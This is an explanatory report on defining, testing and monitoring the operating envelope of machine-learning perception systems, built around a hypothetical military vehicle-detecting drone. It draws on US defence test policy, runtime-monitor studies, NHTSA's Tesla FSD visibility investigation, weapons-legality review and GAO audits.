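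A tester might evaluate the drone's detector on images of ordinary summer farmland, snow scenes from another province, a new type of lorry and pictures taken through a dirty lens. The tester should report the results for familiar and unfamiliar images separately, because otherwise they could make the detector pass or fail by changing the proportion of each.

The Department of Defense also asks testers to define criteria for whether the test is adequate. It gives two examples, without a formula or threshold for either. One is how similar the test data are to the training data. A test set that closely resembles the training set reveals little about how the system performs in new conditions, but a very different one may represent places where nobody intends to fly.

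The other example compares the combinations of features in the test data with those in the place of use. For the drone, testers could count pairs of condition levels. The envelope has 153 permitted pairs, excluding those that involve the sensor, which has only one permitted level. If the test set contains enough vehicles for 138 of them, its coverage is 90 per cent. The 15 missing pairs might be rare in use, or they might include most winter flights, so testers should also report how much of the expected use they account for.

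The Department of Defense gives more detailed technical advice in its guidebook on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building the system:

- Set aside 10 to 30 per cent of the available data for testing, and check that the resulting sets are statistically similar, large enough and representative.
- Find out what the training program was trying to optimise, and whether that matches what the users need.
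- Compare how the model behaves on real and synthetic inputs, including which features influence its answers.
- Map where performance changes smoothly and where it drops suddenly.
- If the developer does not give access to the model itself, design tests of the whole system around known weaknesses, such as sensitivity to small changes in the input.

Setting aside part of an existing collection for testing is convenient, but the test set will lack any conditions missing from the collection. Its images will resemble the training images, so they cannot replace the out-of-distribution part of the independent set. Developers should also assign whole flights, rather than individual video frames, to training or testing. If they assign frames at random, nearly identical pictures of the same lorry will end up in both sets, and the score will be too high.

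### What a passed test supports

Tests cover a small sample of an operating envelope, but people usually want to draw conclusions about all of it. The Department of Defense requires testers to set out the range of operating conditions, gather evidence, and justify their conclusions for that whole range. For the drone, testers would have to explain why results from the tested cells should hold in the others.

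Suppose the drone's testers choose 20 cells that cover every permitted pair of levels, film 400 vehicles in each, and measure a recall of at least 84 per cent in every cell. They could then write:

"Version 3.2, with a confidence threshold of 0.6, has a recall of at least 80 per cent in each of the 20 tested cells, with 95 per cent confidence for each. We expect the same in the other 844 permitted cells, provided any failure there would result from a pair of conditions we tested. We also assume that the vehicles, places and tactics encountered in use resemble those in the test."

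The first sentence is a statistical result, but the second depends on the assumption behind pairwise testing, which failed for many of the questions in Wan and Wang's experiment. A tester can make the second sentence more credible by measuring recall in some randomly chosen cells from the other 844. If 60 such cells all meet the requirement, then by the 3 ÷ p rule probably no more than about 5 per cent of the untested cells fall short, ignoring measurement error. At 400 vehicles per cell, this check would take another 24,000 vehicles.

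No number of tests on the same range can establish the last assumption, because the other side may change its tactics afterwards.

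## Detecting in use that the system has left its envelope

Tests end before a system goes into service, so the system needs a way to check during use whether conditions still match those in the tests. A component called a runtime monitor does this. It can raise an alarm or withhold the model's answer, but it does not make the model more accurate.

### Three monitors for one camera

For a camera that finds the runway during a landing, Dario and colleagues built three monitors, which differ in what they examine.

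A condition monitor compares measured conditions with the written envelope. The envelope for the runway camera limits six measurements, including the aircraft's distance along its approach path, which must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, and its bank angle, which must not exceed 10°. The monitor would take these measurements from satellite navigation and motion sensors and reject the image if any were out of range. Engineers can verify and certify rules this simple. But the envelope also requires clear daylight, and the monitor could not enforce that requirement because the images came without weather records.

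The drone's crew would have a similar problem. They would know the sun's height, the camera angle and the image resolution exactly, but the visibility report might be half an hour old and the satellite image of the snow almost three days old. No instrument on board would measure how much of a vehicle is under a net.

An input monitor compares each image with the training images before the detector processes it. Dario and colleagues used four properties: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edge detail, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. They fitted a curve to the training values of each property and set cutoffs at the extremes, for example to exclude the outermost 1 per cent. The monitor rejects an image if any property falls beyond its cutoffs. It does not interpret the image's content, so a field of solar panels would pass if all four properties were within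 the accepted ranges.

An output monitor examines the model's answer or the calculations that led to it. For each runway it reports, the detector produces a list of numbers just before its final output. Dario and colleagues collected these lists for correct detections on training images, sorted them into groups, and enclosed each group in a box that runs from the lowest to the highest value of each number. The monitor rejects a detection whose numbers lie outside every box. If the detector misses the runway, this monitor has nothing to check.

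Output monitors can also check for simpler signs of trouble, such as a vehicle with impossible proportions or one that appears and vanishes between frames. Dario and colleagues point out that most methods published as out-of-distribution detection are really output monitors, because they use the model's internal numbers or its answers. An operator cannot tell from such a monitor's alarm whether the image was strange or the model misread an ordinary one.

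### What the monitors caught

The researchers trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported a false one. The table's first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images. The last is the error rate among the images the monitors let through, calculated from the other columns.

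| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Condition | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Output | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48 per cent of the errors, but they also rejected 41 per cent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which they take as a sign that the monitors complement each other. The condition and input monitors were barely better than chance, since about 22 per cent of the images each rejected were errors, compared with 20 per cent of all images and 38 per cent of those the output monitor rejected.

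In this test, leaving the written envelope was a poor predictor of whether the detector would fail. The condition monitor still has some use, because the developers have evidence only for conditions inside the limits, and a detector that happens to work outside them may later fail. But Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject so many correct answers are not ready for safety-critical systems.

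The input monitor may also raise far more false alarms in a new place than its training images suggest. With the paper's example cut-off of 1 per cent for each of four properties, it should reject no more than about 4 per cent of images like those in the training set. It rejected 19 per cent of the test images, which showed other runways and included some views from outside the envelope.

Dario and colleagues then damaged the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The next table gives three of the fifteen cases, with the monitors' results converted into shares of the errors and of the correct answers.

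| Damage | Detector's error rate | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct answers rejected | Output monitor: errors caught | Output monitor: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

In heavy fog, the input monitor rejected almost every image, although the detector was still correct on 71 per cent of the images. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. That may be true for an airliner, but a drone in a foggy valley would lose the use of its detector for most of the winter.

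Medium blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the input monitor rejected 19 per cent of the blurred images, the same share as for undamaged images. This kind of blur probably changes the four properties too little for the monitor to detect it.

Under heavy noise, the output monitor rejected correct answers far more often than errors, probably because the detector usually failed by reporting no runway, which left the monitor no output to check.

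### Scores for unfamiliar images

Four properties summarize an image only crudely, and researchers have developed many other scores. They designed most of these for models that give a whole image one label, and few for detectors.

The simplest is the model's own confidence. A classifier calculates a raw score z for each possible answer and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

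A monitor can reject an image if the model's highest confidence is too low. But softmax, which converts raw scores into confidences, keeps only the differences between the scores, so raw scores of 2 and 0 give the same highest confidence, 0.88, as 12 and 10. An energy score, ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the zⱼ are the raw scores, is about 2.1 for the first pair and 12.1 for the second. A low value suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Both measures come from the model whose reliability is in question, and the Air Force's recogniser, which gave wrong answers with high confidence, would have passed most confidence thresholds.

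Distance scores use the model's internal features, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. If μₖ is the average of feature k over the training images and sₖ is its usual spread, a simple version is

D² = Σₖ (hₖ − μₖ)² ÷ sₖ²

where h is the list of features for the new image. The full version, called the Mahalanobis distance, also allows for features that vary together. Another method measures the distance to the nearest training images, much as the kernel-based boundaries do with recorded conditions. The weakness is that training keeps features that help to find vehicles and may discard whatever is new about a scene. A field of solar panels could end up at the same point as a car park.

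Disagreement scores need several models, trained on the same images with different random seeds. If model m gives an answer the confidence pₘ, and p̄ is the average over M models, the disagreement is

u = (1 ÷ M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)²

Five models that all give 0.6 have a disagreement of 0. Five that give 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 have the same average but a disagreement of 0.11. The method uses underspecification, which lets such models diverge on unfamiliar images. However, models that learned the same shortcut will make the same mistake. Five models also need about five times the computing power of one, which is a problem on a small drone.

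All these scores need a threshold. *Out of Distribution Detection*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), calls the choice "somewhat arbitrary" for methods that look only at the data. Even defining an unfamiliar input as one that could never occur in the training data is hard, because most statistical distributions give every value some probability, however small. In SEI's opening example, which is close to the drone's case, a surveillance system trained on vehicles in the desert is moved to snowy mountains and mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

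### How researchers grade the scores

The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Another common measure is the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

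If a detector's scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, then even with an AUROC of 0.95, a detector set to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar images will also flag 25 per cent of the familiar ones.

A monitor's grade also depends on which unfamiliar images the researchers choose. A standard test mixes small photographs of animals and vehicles with pictures of house numbers, which differ from them in almost every respect. The drone is more likely to encounter a smaller change, such as the same lorries in another province. Dario and colleagues also object that a model can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one, so output monitors should be graded by whether they catch errors.

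Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that realistic shifts are much harder to detect. A monitor tracking the average confidence of Kolluru and colleagues' crop model would have shown only a small dip outside the growing season, despite the large loss of accuracy. One tracking input drift in Shakhovska and colleagues' Telegram experiment would have indicated an improvement after March, while accuracy kept falling. The detection methods built on CLIP also had difficulty with satellite images. These results come from different tasks with different scores, and none involves a drone, so they do not give a detection rate that a drone's developers could use.

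### Alarm arithmetic

At ten frames a second, the drone's camera takes 36,000 frames an hour. If the monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal frames, it raises 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds on average.

Most alarms would be false even on a flight that sometimes left the envelope. Suppose 1 per cent of frames are outside it, and the monitor flags 60 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. In an hour of 36,000 frames, it would flag 216 correctly and 1,782 wrongly, so almost nine alarms in ten would be false. If the developers adjusted only the threshold, they would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.003 per cent to get one false alarm an hour, and the monitor would then miss many more of the frames outside the envelope.

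They can do better by combining frames. Suppose the monitor assesses each second of video separately and raises an alarm only if it flags at least k of that second's ten frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of an alarm comes from the same kind of sum that Pai used for twelve images of a sign. The table is for a hypothetical monitor that flags 5 per cent of normal frames and 60 per cent of frames outside the envelope.

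| Frames needed for an alarm | False alarms per hour | Chance of an alarm in a second outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Every flagged frame counts | 1,800 | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 10 | 41 | 99% |
| 4 of 10 | 3.7 | 95% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.23 | 83% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.01 | 63% |

Requiring five frames reduces false alarms to about one every four hours, but the monitor then misses 17 per cent of the seconds spent outside the envelope. It checks again in the next second, so if the conditions persist for two full seconds, it raises an alarm in 97 per cent of cases. It will usually miss a flash of glare that lasts three frames.

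The rule also adds a delay, because the first full second of abnormal video ends one to two seconds after the change. In that time a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers at most 30 metres, which hardly matters, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers up to 56 metres.

The low false-alarm figures hold only if successive video frames are independent, and they are not. If the monitor's false flags take up 5 per cent of an hour and all come in ten-second runs, there are 18 runs, and every rule in the table gives 18 false alarms an hour. Missed detections also come in runs, because a monitor that is insensitive to blur will stay insensitive to it for the whole flight. Testers should therefore count alarms per hour over complete flights rather than extrapolate from a single-frame rate.

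### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The largest public dispute over a runtime monitor concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.4 million vehicles in October 2024, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). In March 2026, NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, which is required before it can seek a recall.

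NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, in each of which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

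Tesla began developing an update to the software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

This evidence does not establish how well the monitor works. NHTSA has raised concerns but has not announced that it found a defect. It selected the nine crashes because something went wrong, and the document has no figures for how often the software warned drivers in time or needlessly. There may also be more such crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search.

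NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks Tesla for the missing figures. Tesla must state how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, to illustrate its "operating envelope". Tesla must also describe any conditions that the system cannot recognise, and state how long the software takes, after an obstruction comes into view, to recognise it, alert the driver and disengage.

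The letter also covers the trade-off in the table above. NHTSA asks for the thresholds, the counts of correct and false detections, and any effect on missed detections from software changes Tesla made to reduce false alarms and needless braking. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Drivers find false alarms less annoying when the alert is less noticeable, but they may also overlook a real warning.

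Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer the question about false detections. Outsiders may learn little from the answers. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's web page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, treats the investigation as ongoing.

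### What should follow an alarm

The system can hand control to a person, fall back to a less capable mode, abort the task, or continue with a warning. The right choice depends on how serious a mistake would be, what would be lost by using the fallback, and how much time is left.

Handing over works only if

time to raise the alarm + time for the person to respond < time until the danger

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour in fog, with visibility of 100 metres, when a stationary lorry comes into view. If the monitor takes two seconds to raise an alarm, the car is by then 44 metres from the lorry. Hard braking from that speed takes about 55 metres on a dry road, so even a driver who reacted instantly would hit the lorry. The alarm has to come earlier, while the fog is still thickening, so its threshold must be set well inside the true limit, which causes more false alarms.

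The person must also be alert. The driver in the October crash reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they have not confirmed that it was active. In 2025 NHTSA raised a concern that some of Tesla's messages implied that the system could operate safely without the driver continuously monitoring it. The drone's crew can take over by searching the video themselves, but in thick fog they would see no more than the detector does.

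Stopping is not always safe either. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars had stopped in response to an alarm. Needless braking may be less dangerous. NHTSA closed a separate investigation of unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (Reuters, 2026).

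A drone that only searches for vehicles can respond to an alarm less drastically. If the alarm concerns image resolution or viewing angle, the envelope already specifies the remedy. If the input monitor keeps flagging the scene, the software can switch to the less capable mode proposed for deep snow, in which the detector only suggests places for a person to look. The drone can also reasonably keep searching and warn the crew, provided that warnings are rare enough for the crew to read, because a missed vehicle does no more harm than it would have without the drone. If a report could lead to an attack, the software should withhold it until a person has confirmed the target by other means.

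Aborting a mission requires a way to return that does not depend on whatever has failed. If fog has degraded the camera a drone navigates by, the drone cannot rely on that camera to get out of the fog, and jamming may have cut its link to the crew.

Sometimes no action is safe by the time the alarm sounds. The envelope for the runway camera extends to 0.08 nautical miles, or 148 metres, from the runway. At 70 metres a second, an aircraft covers that distance in about two seconds, roughly the time the ten-frame rule can take to raise an alarm. Engineers have to deal with this case in the design, for example by adding a second, independent means of finding the runway, or by requiring the crew to abandon the approach earlier unless every monitor is clear. Similarly, if fog could close in behind the drone, its planners have to decide before take-off whether to cancel the flight, or to choose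 a field where the drone can land and accept that they may lose the drone.

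## Who must state the envelope and how it reaches the user

Planners can make that decision only if they have been told the drone's limits. The developer knows those limits best but may never meet anyone who flies the drone. The information goes through testers, lawyers, buyers and commanders, and each tends to pass on a shorter document than they received.

### From the developer to the tester

The developer has to write the first version of the envelope, because nobody else knows where the training images were taken, which earlier versions failed, or which confidence threshold was used to calculate the figures. Testers who receive only the finished software can measure its errors but have to guess where to look for them. If the developer's records show only 40 training images of patchy snow under a low sun, the testers know to plan flights in those conditions.

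US Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 makes the programme manager, the official in charge of developing and buying a system, responsible for giving operational testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers also advise on the contract so that it lets them examine the developer's models and training methods closely enough to check the developer's results. They must then define the operational space themselves and justify the system's performance across all of it. The developer therefore does not make the final decision about the conditions, which is sensible because a developer benefits from describing them favourably.

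The manual took effect in December 2024 and applies to AI-enabled systems whichever purchasing route the department uses. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone's detector did. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or plans. The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for these two types mature.

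This exclusion leaves a gap in systems that combine several models. Suppose the drone's maker adds a language model that summarizes the detector's reports for the commander. The manual would cover the detector but not the summary, which could omit the condition that made a report unreliable. The gap already matters in practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined ten military AI projects in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is usually built on generative models.

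### What the lawyer needs

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes this to mean the weapon's normal or expected use, so reviewers need not consider every possible misuse. The Protocol does not prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their findings. It binds the United Kingdom. The United States has not ratified it but reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy.

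The expected use of a rifle needs little description, but the legality of a weapon that relies on a recogniser can depend on the same conditions as its accuracy. International law forbids attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. A drone that struck whatever its detector reported might satisfy that rule over empty desert but break it over a town. A lawyer reviewing such a weapon therefore needs the envelope's conditions and error rates, and an estimate of how many civilians and civilian vehicles will be present.

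The drone's hypothetical envelope shows how a summary could mislead a lawyer. The detector's task is to mark every vehicle, whoever owns it, so a precision of 85 per cent means that 85 per cent of its reports are vehicles of some kind. If one vehicle in ten in the area is military, and the detector finds military and civilian vehicles equally well, then

share of reports that are military vehicles = 0.85 × 0.10 = 8.5 per cent

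A lawyer who saw only "85 per cent precision" could mistake it for the share of the detector's reports that identify lawful targets. The detector might still be lawful as an aid to a person who identifies the target by other means. If so, the review should record that condition, and someone has to add it to the envelope, because the developer could not have known it.

Test results also have to get back to the lawyer. A legal review early in development relies on predicted performance. If later tests show twice as many false alarms in built-up areas as predicted, the legal conclusion may no longer hold, but the lawyer will not know unless the testers are obliged to report it.

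The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, adds duties. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Tests must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive opponent. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for instructions. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve autonomous weapons (those that can select and attack targets without further human action) before formal development and again before fielding.

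A drone that only searches for vehicles would not need this approval. A semi-autonomous drone, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, generally would not need it either, even if the operator picked the targets from the detector's reports. The directive's definitions thus affect how closely senior officials examine the envelope. These definitions were still in dispute in July 2026, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for an update rather than an overhaul.

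The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, applies to AI throughout British defence, not only to weapons. Its first part, from November 2024, sets out how teams should put the ministry's five ethical principles for AI into practice. The reliability principle comes closest to an operating envelope. It requires systems to perform within acceptable limits and the ministry to keep reviewing those limits, particularly when a system learns or moves to a new context. Defence ministries revise such documents, so a buyer should confirm the current edition before writing one into a contract.

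### What the buyer can secure

The buyer has to state the whole envelope in the contract, because a developer could otherwise meet a requirement for "80 per cent recall" by testing only in open desert.

The buyer also needs rights to the labelled test images and the software that scores the results. Without them, an army that moves the drone to another country must pay the developer whatever it charges to repeat the test. These rights are easiest to obtain before the first purchase, when the developer still wants the sale.

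Buyers could learn such things from each other. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, and recommends that they collect lessons from past purchases and apply them to later ones. *Under new management* (Williams 2026) reports that in July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. One office responsible for many drones could require common definitions, so that "patchy snow" meant the same thing on every data sheet.

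### What reaches the commander

The commander can end up with a false impression even if each document in the chain is accurate for its own purpose. The table shows how this could happen with the drone's recall figure.

| Document | What it might contain about recall |
|---|---|
| Developer's envelope | At least 80% at every permitted level of eight conditions, for version 3.2 with a threshold of 0.6 |
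| Test report | At least 80% in each of 20 tested cells, with 95% confidence for each |
| Purchase summary | Meets the 80% requirement |
| Commander's briefing | Finds four vehicles out of five |

The briefing omits the areas that the drone may not search, where opponents may keep most of their vehicles.

A commander can use a one-page summary instead of the whole test report. It could include a map of the permitted squares, the limits on visibility and sun height, what to do outside those squares or limits, and a warning that finding nothing in a search does not rule out something hidden in woods or under netting. It should also give the model's version number and the date the figures expire.

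Testers can check whether the page works. The Department of Defense requires them to assess how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions across its operating envelope, including when it leaves the envelope, and to evaluate the instructions given to users. For the drone, testers might show each operator 40 scenes, half of them outside the limits, and ask whether the operator would rely on the detector in each one. Guessing would give about 20 correct answers. An operator who got 28 right would still make the wrong choice in 12 scenes, and improving the detector would not correct those mistakes.

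Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that human control of a military AI system depends on a robust understanding of its operating boundaries (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). He said this understanding comes from training as well as from development and testing.

This understanding is harder to apply if the software initiates the action. The US military revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and future systems as ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational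 decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

If a person starts each action, that person can first consult the page that lists the limits. If the software starts it, the limits must also be in the software, and a monitor must enforce them. A limit on sun height would be easy to enforce this way, but a limit on concealment would not, so a commander would have to exclude areas where netting is likely before switching the system on.

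### Practice in ten Pentagon projects

GAO's October 2026 review offers some evidence of how well the information reaches users. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), GAO asked ten parts of the Department of Defense about one AI project each between 12 June and 14 August 2025. Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.

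The six who identified risks may be more reassuring than those who found none, because every recogniser fails in some conditions and an office that has found no such conditions may not have looked. The three who did not know about monitoring are more worrying, although their projects may still add it. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the ten were at an early stage (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

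The sample is also small. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and GAO cautioned that ten selected cases cannot show how common these answers are. The survey predates the department's January 2026 AI strategy, so it does not measure the strategy's effects.

Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's six "Responsible AI" tenets, one of which encourages real-time monitoring. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and Czyz pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction. An office can therefore leave monitoring out of its requirements without breaking a binding rule, unless another policy, such as Manual 5000.101, covers the project.

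The division responsible for these tenets could help, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, Military Times reports, and officials thought further hiring unlikely during a reorganisation. A council that shares advice between the department's components did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said more collaboration could have eased problems they faced in that period. If one service learned that a type of detector failed in snow, the council would be an obvious place to warn the others. The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing, but by 22 October it had done neither, a GAO representative told NPR.

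### Faster fielding or more testing

The case for fielding systems sooner starts with how long weapons take to develop. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2025) found that the department expected 79 of its major programmes to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capabilities. Even a detector developed in a quarter of that time could arrive with a test record based on outdated vehicles and camouflage. Early use would also show developers conditions that nobody had thought to list, and planning cannot guarantee finding them all in advance.

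Hegseth argued in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports. The strategy issued that month sets new timelines for AI development and allows waivers of test rules that no statute requires. In May 2025, he had already told the department's operational test office to cut civilian staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by statute. A further order in November 2025 called for less test oversight and simpler test requirements.

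Former directors of the test office have warned against the staff cuts. In September 2026, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they were concerned the department was putting faster adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

By law, the test office must approve operational test plans for major programmes, but a small drone's vehicle detector is unlikely to belong to one. Many of the measures that would protect the detector's envelope, such as giving testers access to training data, withholding a test set from the developer, and detecting changes in the input, come from the department's own manual, so officials could waive them without asking Congress.

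GAO found that tests often reveal problems that began with unrealistic plans, and it rejects the idea that testing itself is the main cause of delay. It recommends involving testers from the start, testing in repeated short cycles and gathering users' opinions throughout. This approach suits learned models, because each cycle can test a new version and add conditions that the previous cycle exposed. The department accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. GAO finished its draft before the November order, so it did not assess whether that order would help.

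Learning from use also has a weakness that GAO's general argument does not cover. Vehicles that the detector misses do not appear in its reports, so crews who check only the reports can learn its precision but not its recall. To find the misses, people have to search a random sample of the video without relying on the detector. If recall is about 80 per cent, they would need around 250 independent vehicles to estimate it to within 5 percentage points.

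Early fielding is therefore reasonable for a drone that suggests places for a person to look, provided somebody does this counting. It is much harder to defend when a report could lead to an attack, since the first evidence of a missing condition might be a strike on civilians. Both uses need staff to do the counting, so an army that fields systems faster while cutting its testers may learn little from the experience.

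### What should reopen the envelope

Someone must maintain the envelope after the purchase. The Department of Defense requires the programme manager to set the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding. The test strategy must list which measures to re-evaluate when sensors, data or threats change, and include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or environment. The manual leaves the choice of triggers to each programme. For the drone, the triggers might look like this.

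| Change | Entries it affects | First response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained or compressed model | All recall and false-alarm figures | Keep the old version until the new one passes | Independent tester |
| New camera or camera software | Sensor and image resolution, then all error rates | Switch the detector off | Independent tester |
| New country or season | Terrain, ground cover and target frequency | Use the detector only as an aid to a person | Commander, on the tester's advice |
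| New netting or decoys | Concealment and false alarms | Withdraw the affected figures | Named officer in the theatre |
| Reports now used for attacks | Permitted use and required precision | Forbid the new use | Legal reviewer |

Anyone responsible for the drone in the field may narrow the envelope immediately, but widening it requires test evidence and the tester's agreement. In an emergency, a commander may still fly the drone outside the limits. The crew should know that the performance figures no longer apply, and the commander should record the decision so that developers can use the flight video afterwards.

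Testers can test a new version of the model in a few hours by running it on stored images of the 3,200 vehicles from the drone's original test. They must keep those images secret and replace some of them regularly. If the camera changes, they have to film again, because images from the old camera cannot show how the detector handles the new one's colours and noise.

Some changes happen without notice, so the programme also needs a routine check. Each month, people could search enough randomly chosen video to find 100 vehicles and count how many the detector had reported. A count of 72 or fewer would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If true recall were still exactly at the 80 per cent limit and each detection were independent of the others, a count that low would occur only 3.4 per cent of the time. If recall had fallen to 65 per cent, the check would catch it in about 94 per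 cent of months. A detector that stayed exactly at the limit would set off at least one needless investigation in about a third of years, which is tolerable. The reviewers should also check extra video from the rare conditions that worry them most and report those results separately.

The programme should settle who has the authority before a dispute arises. Representative Don Bacon told a hearing in May 2025 that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times. A programme manager may want to avoid the cost and embarrassment of a withdrawal, and a commander may need the drone tomorrow. An independent tester is best placed to decide whether the figures still hold, while the commander decides whether the mission justifies flying without them.

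The decision then has to reach every crew. A withdrawn limit may remain on printed cards and saved maps for months. At start-up, the drone's software could prompt the operator to enter the card's version number and expiry date, and keep the detector off if the version is out of date or the card has expired.
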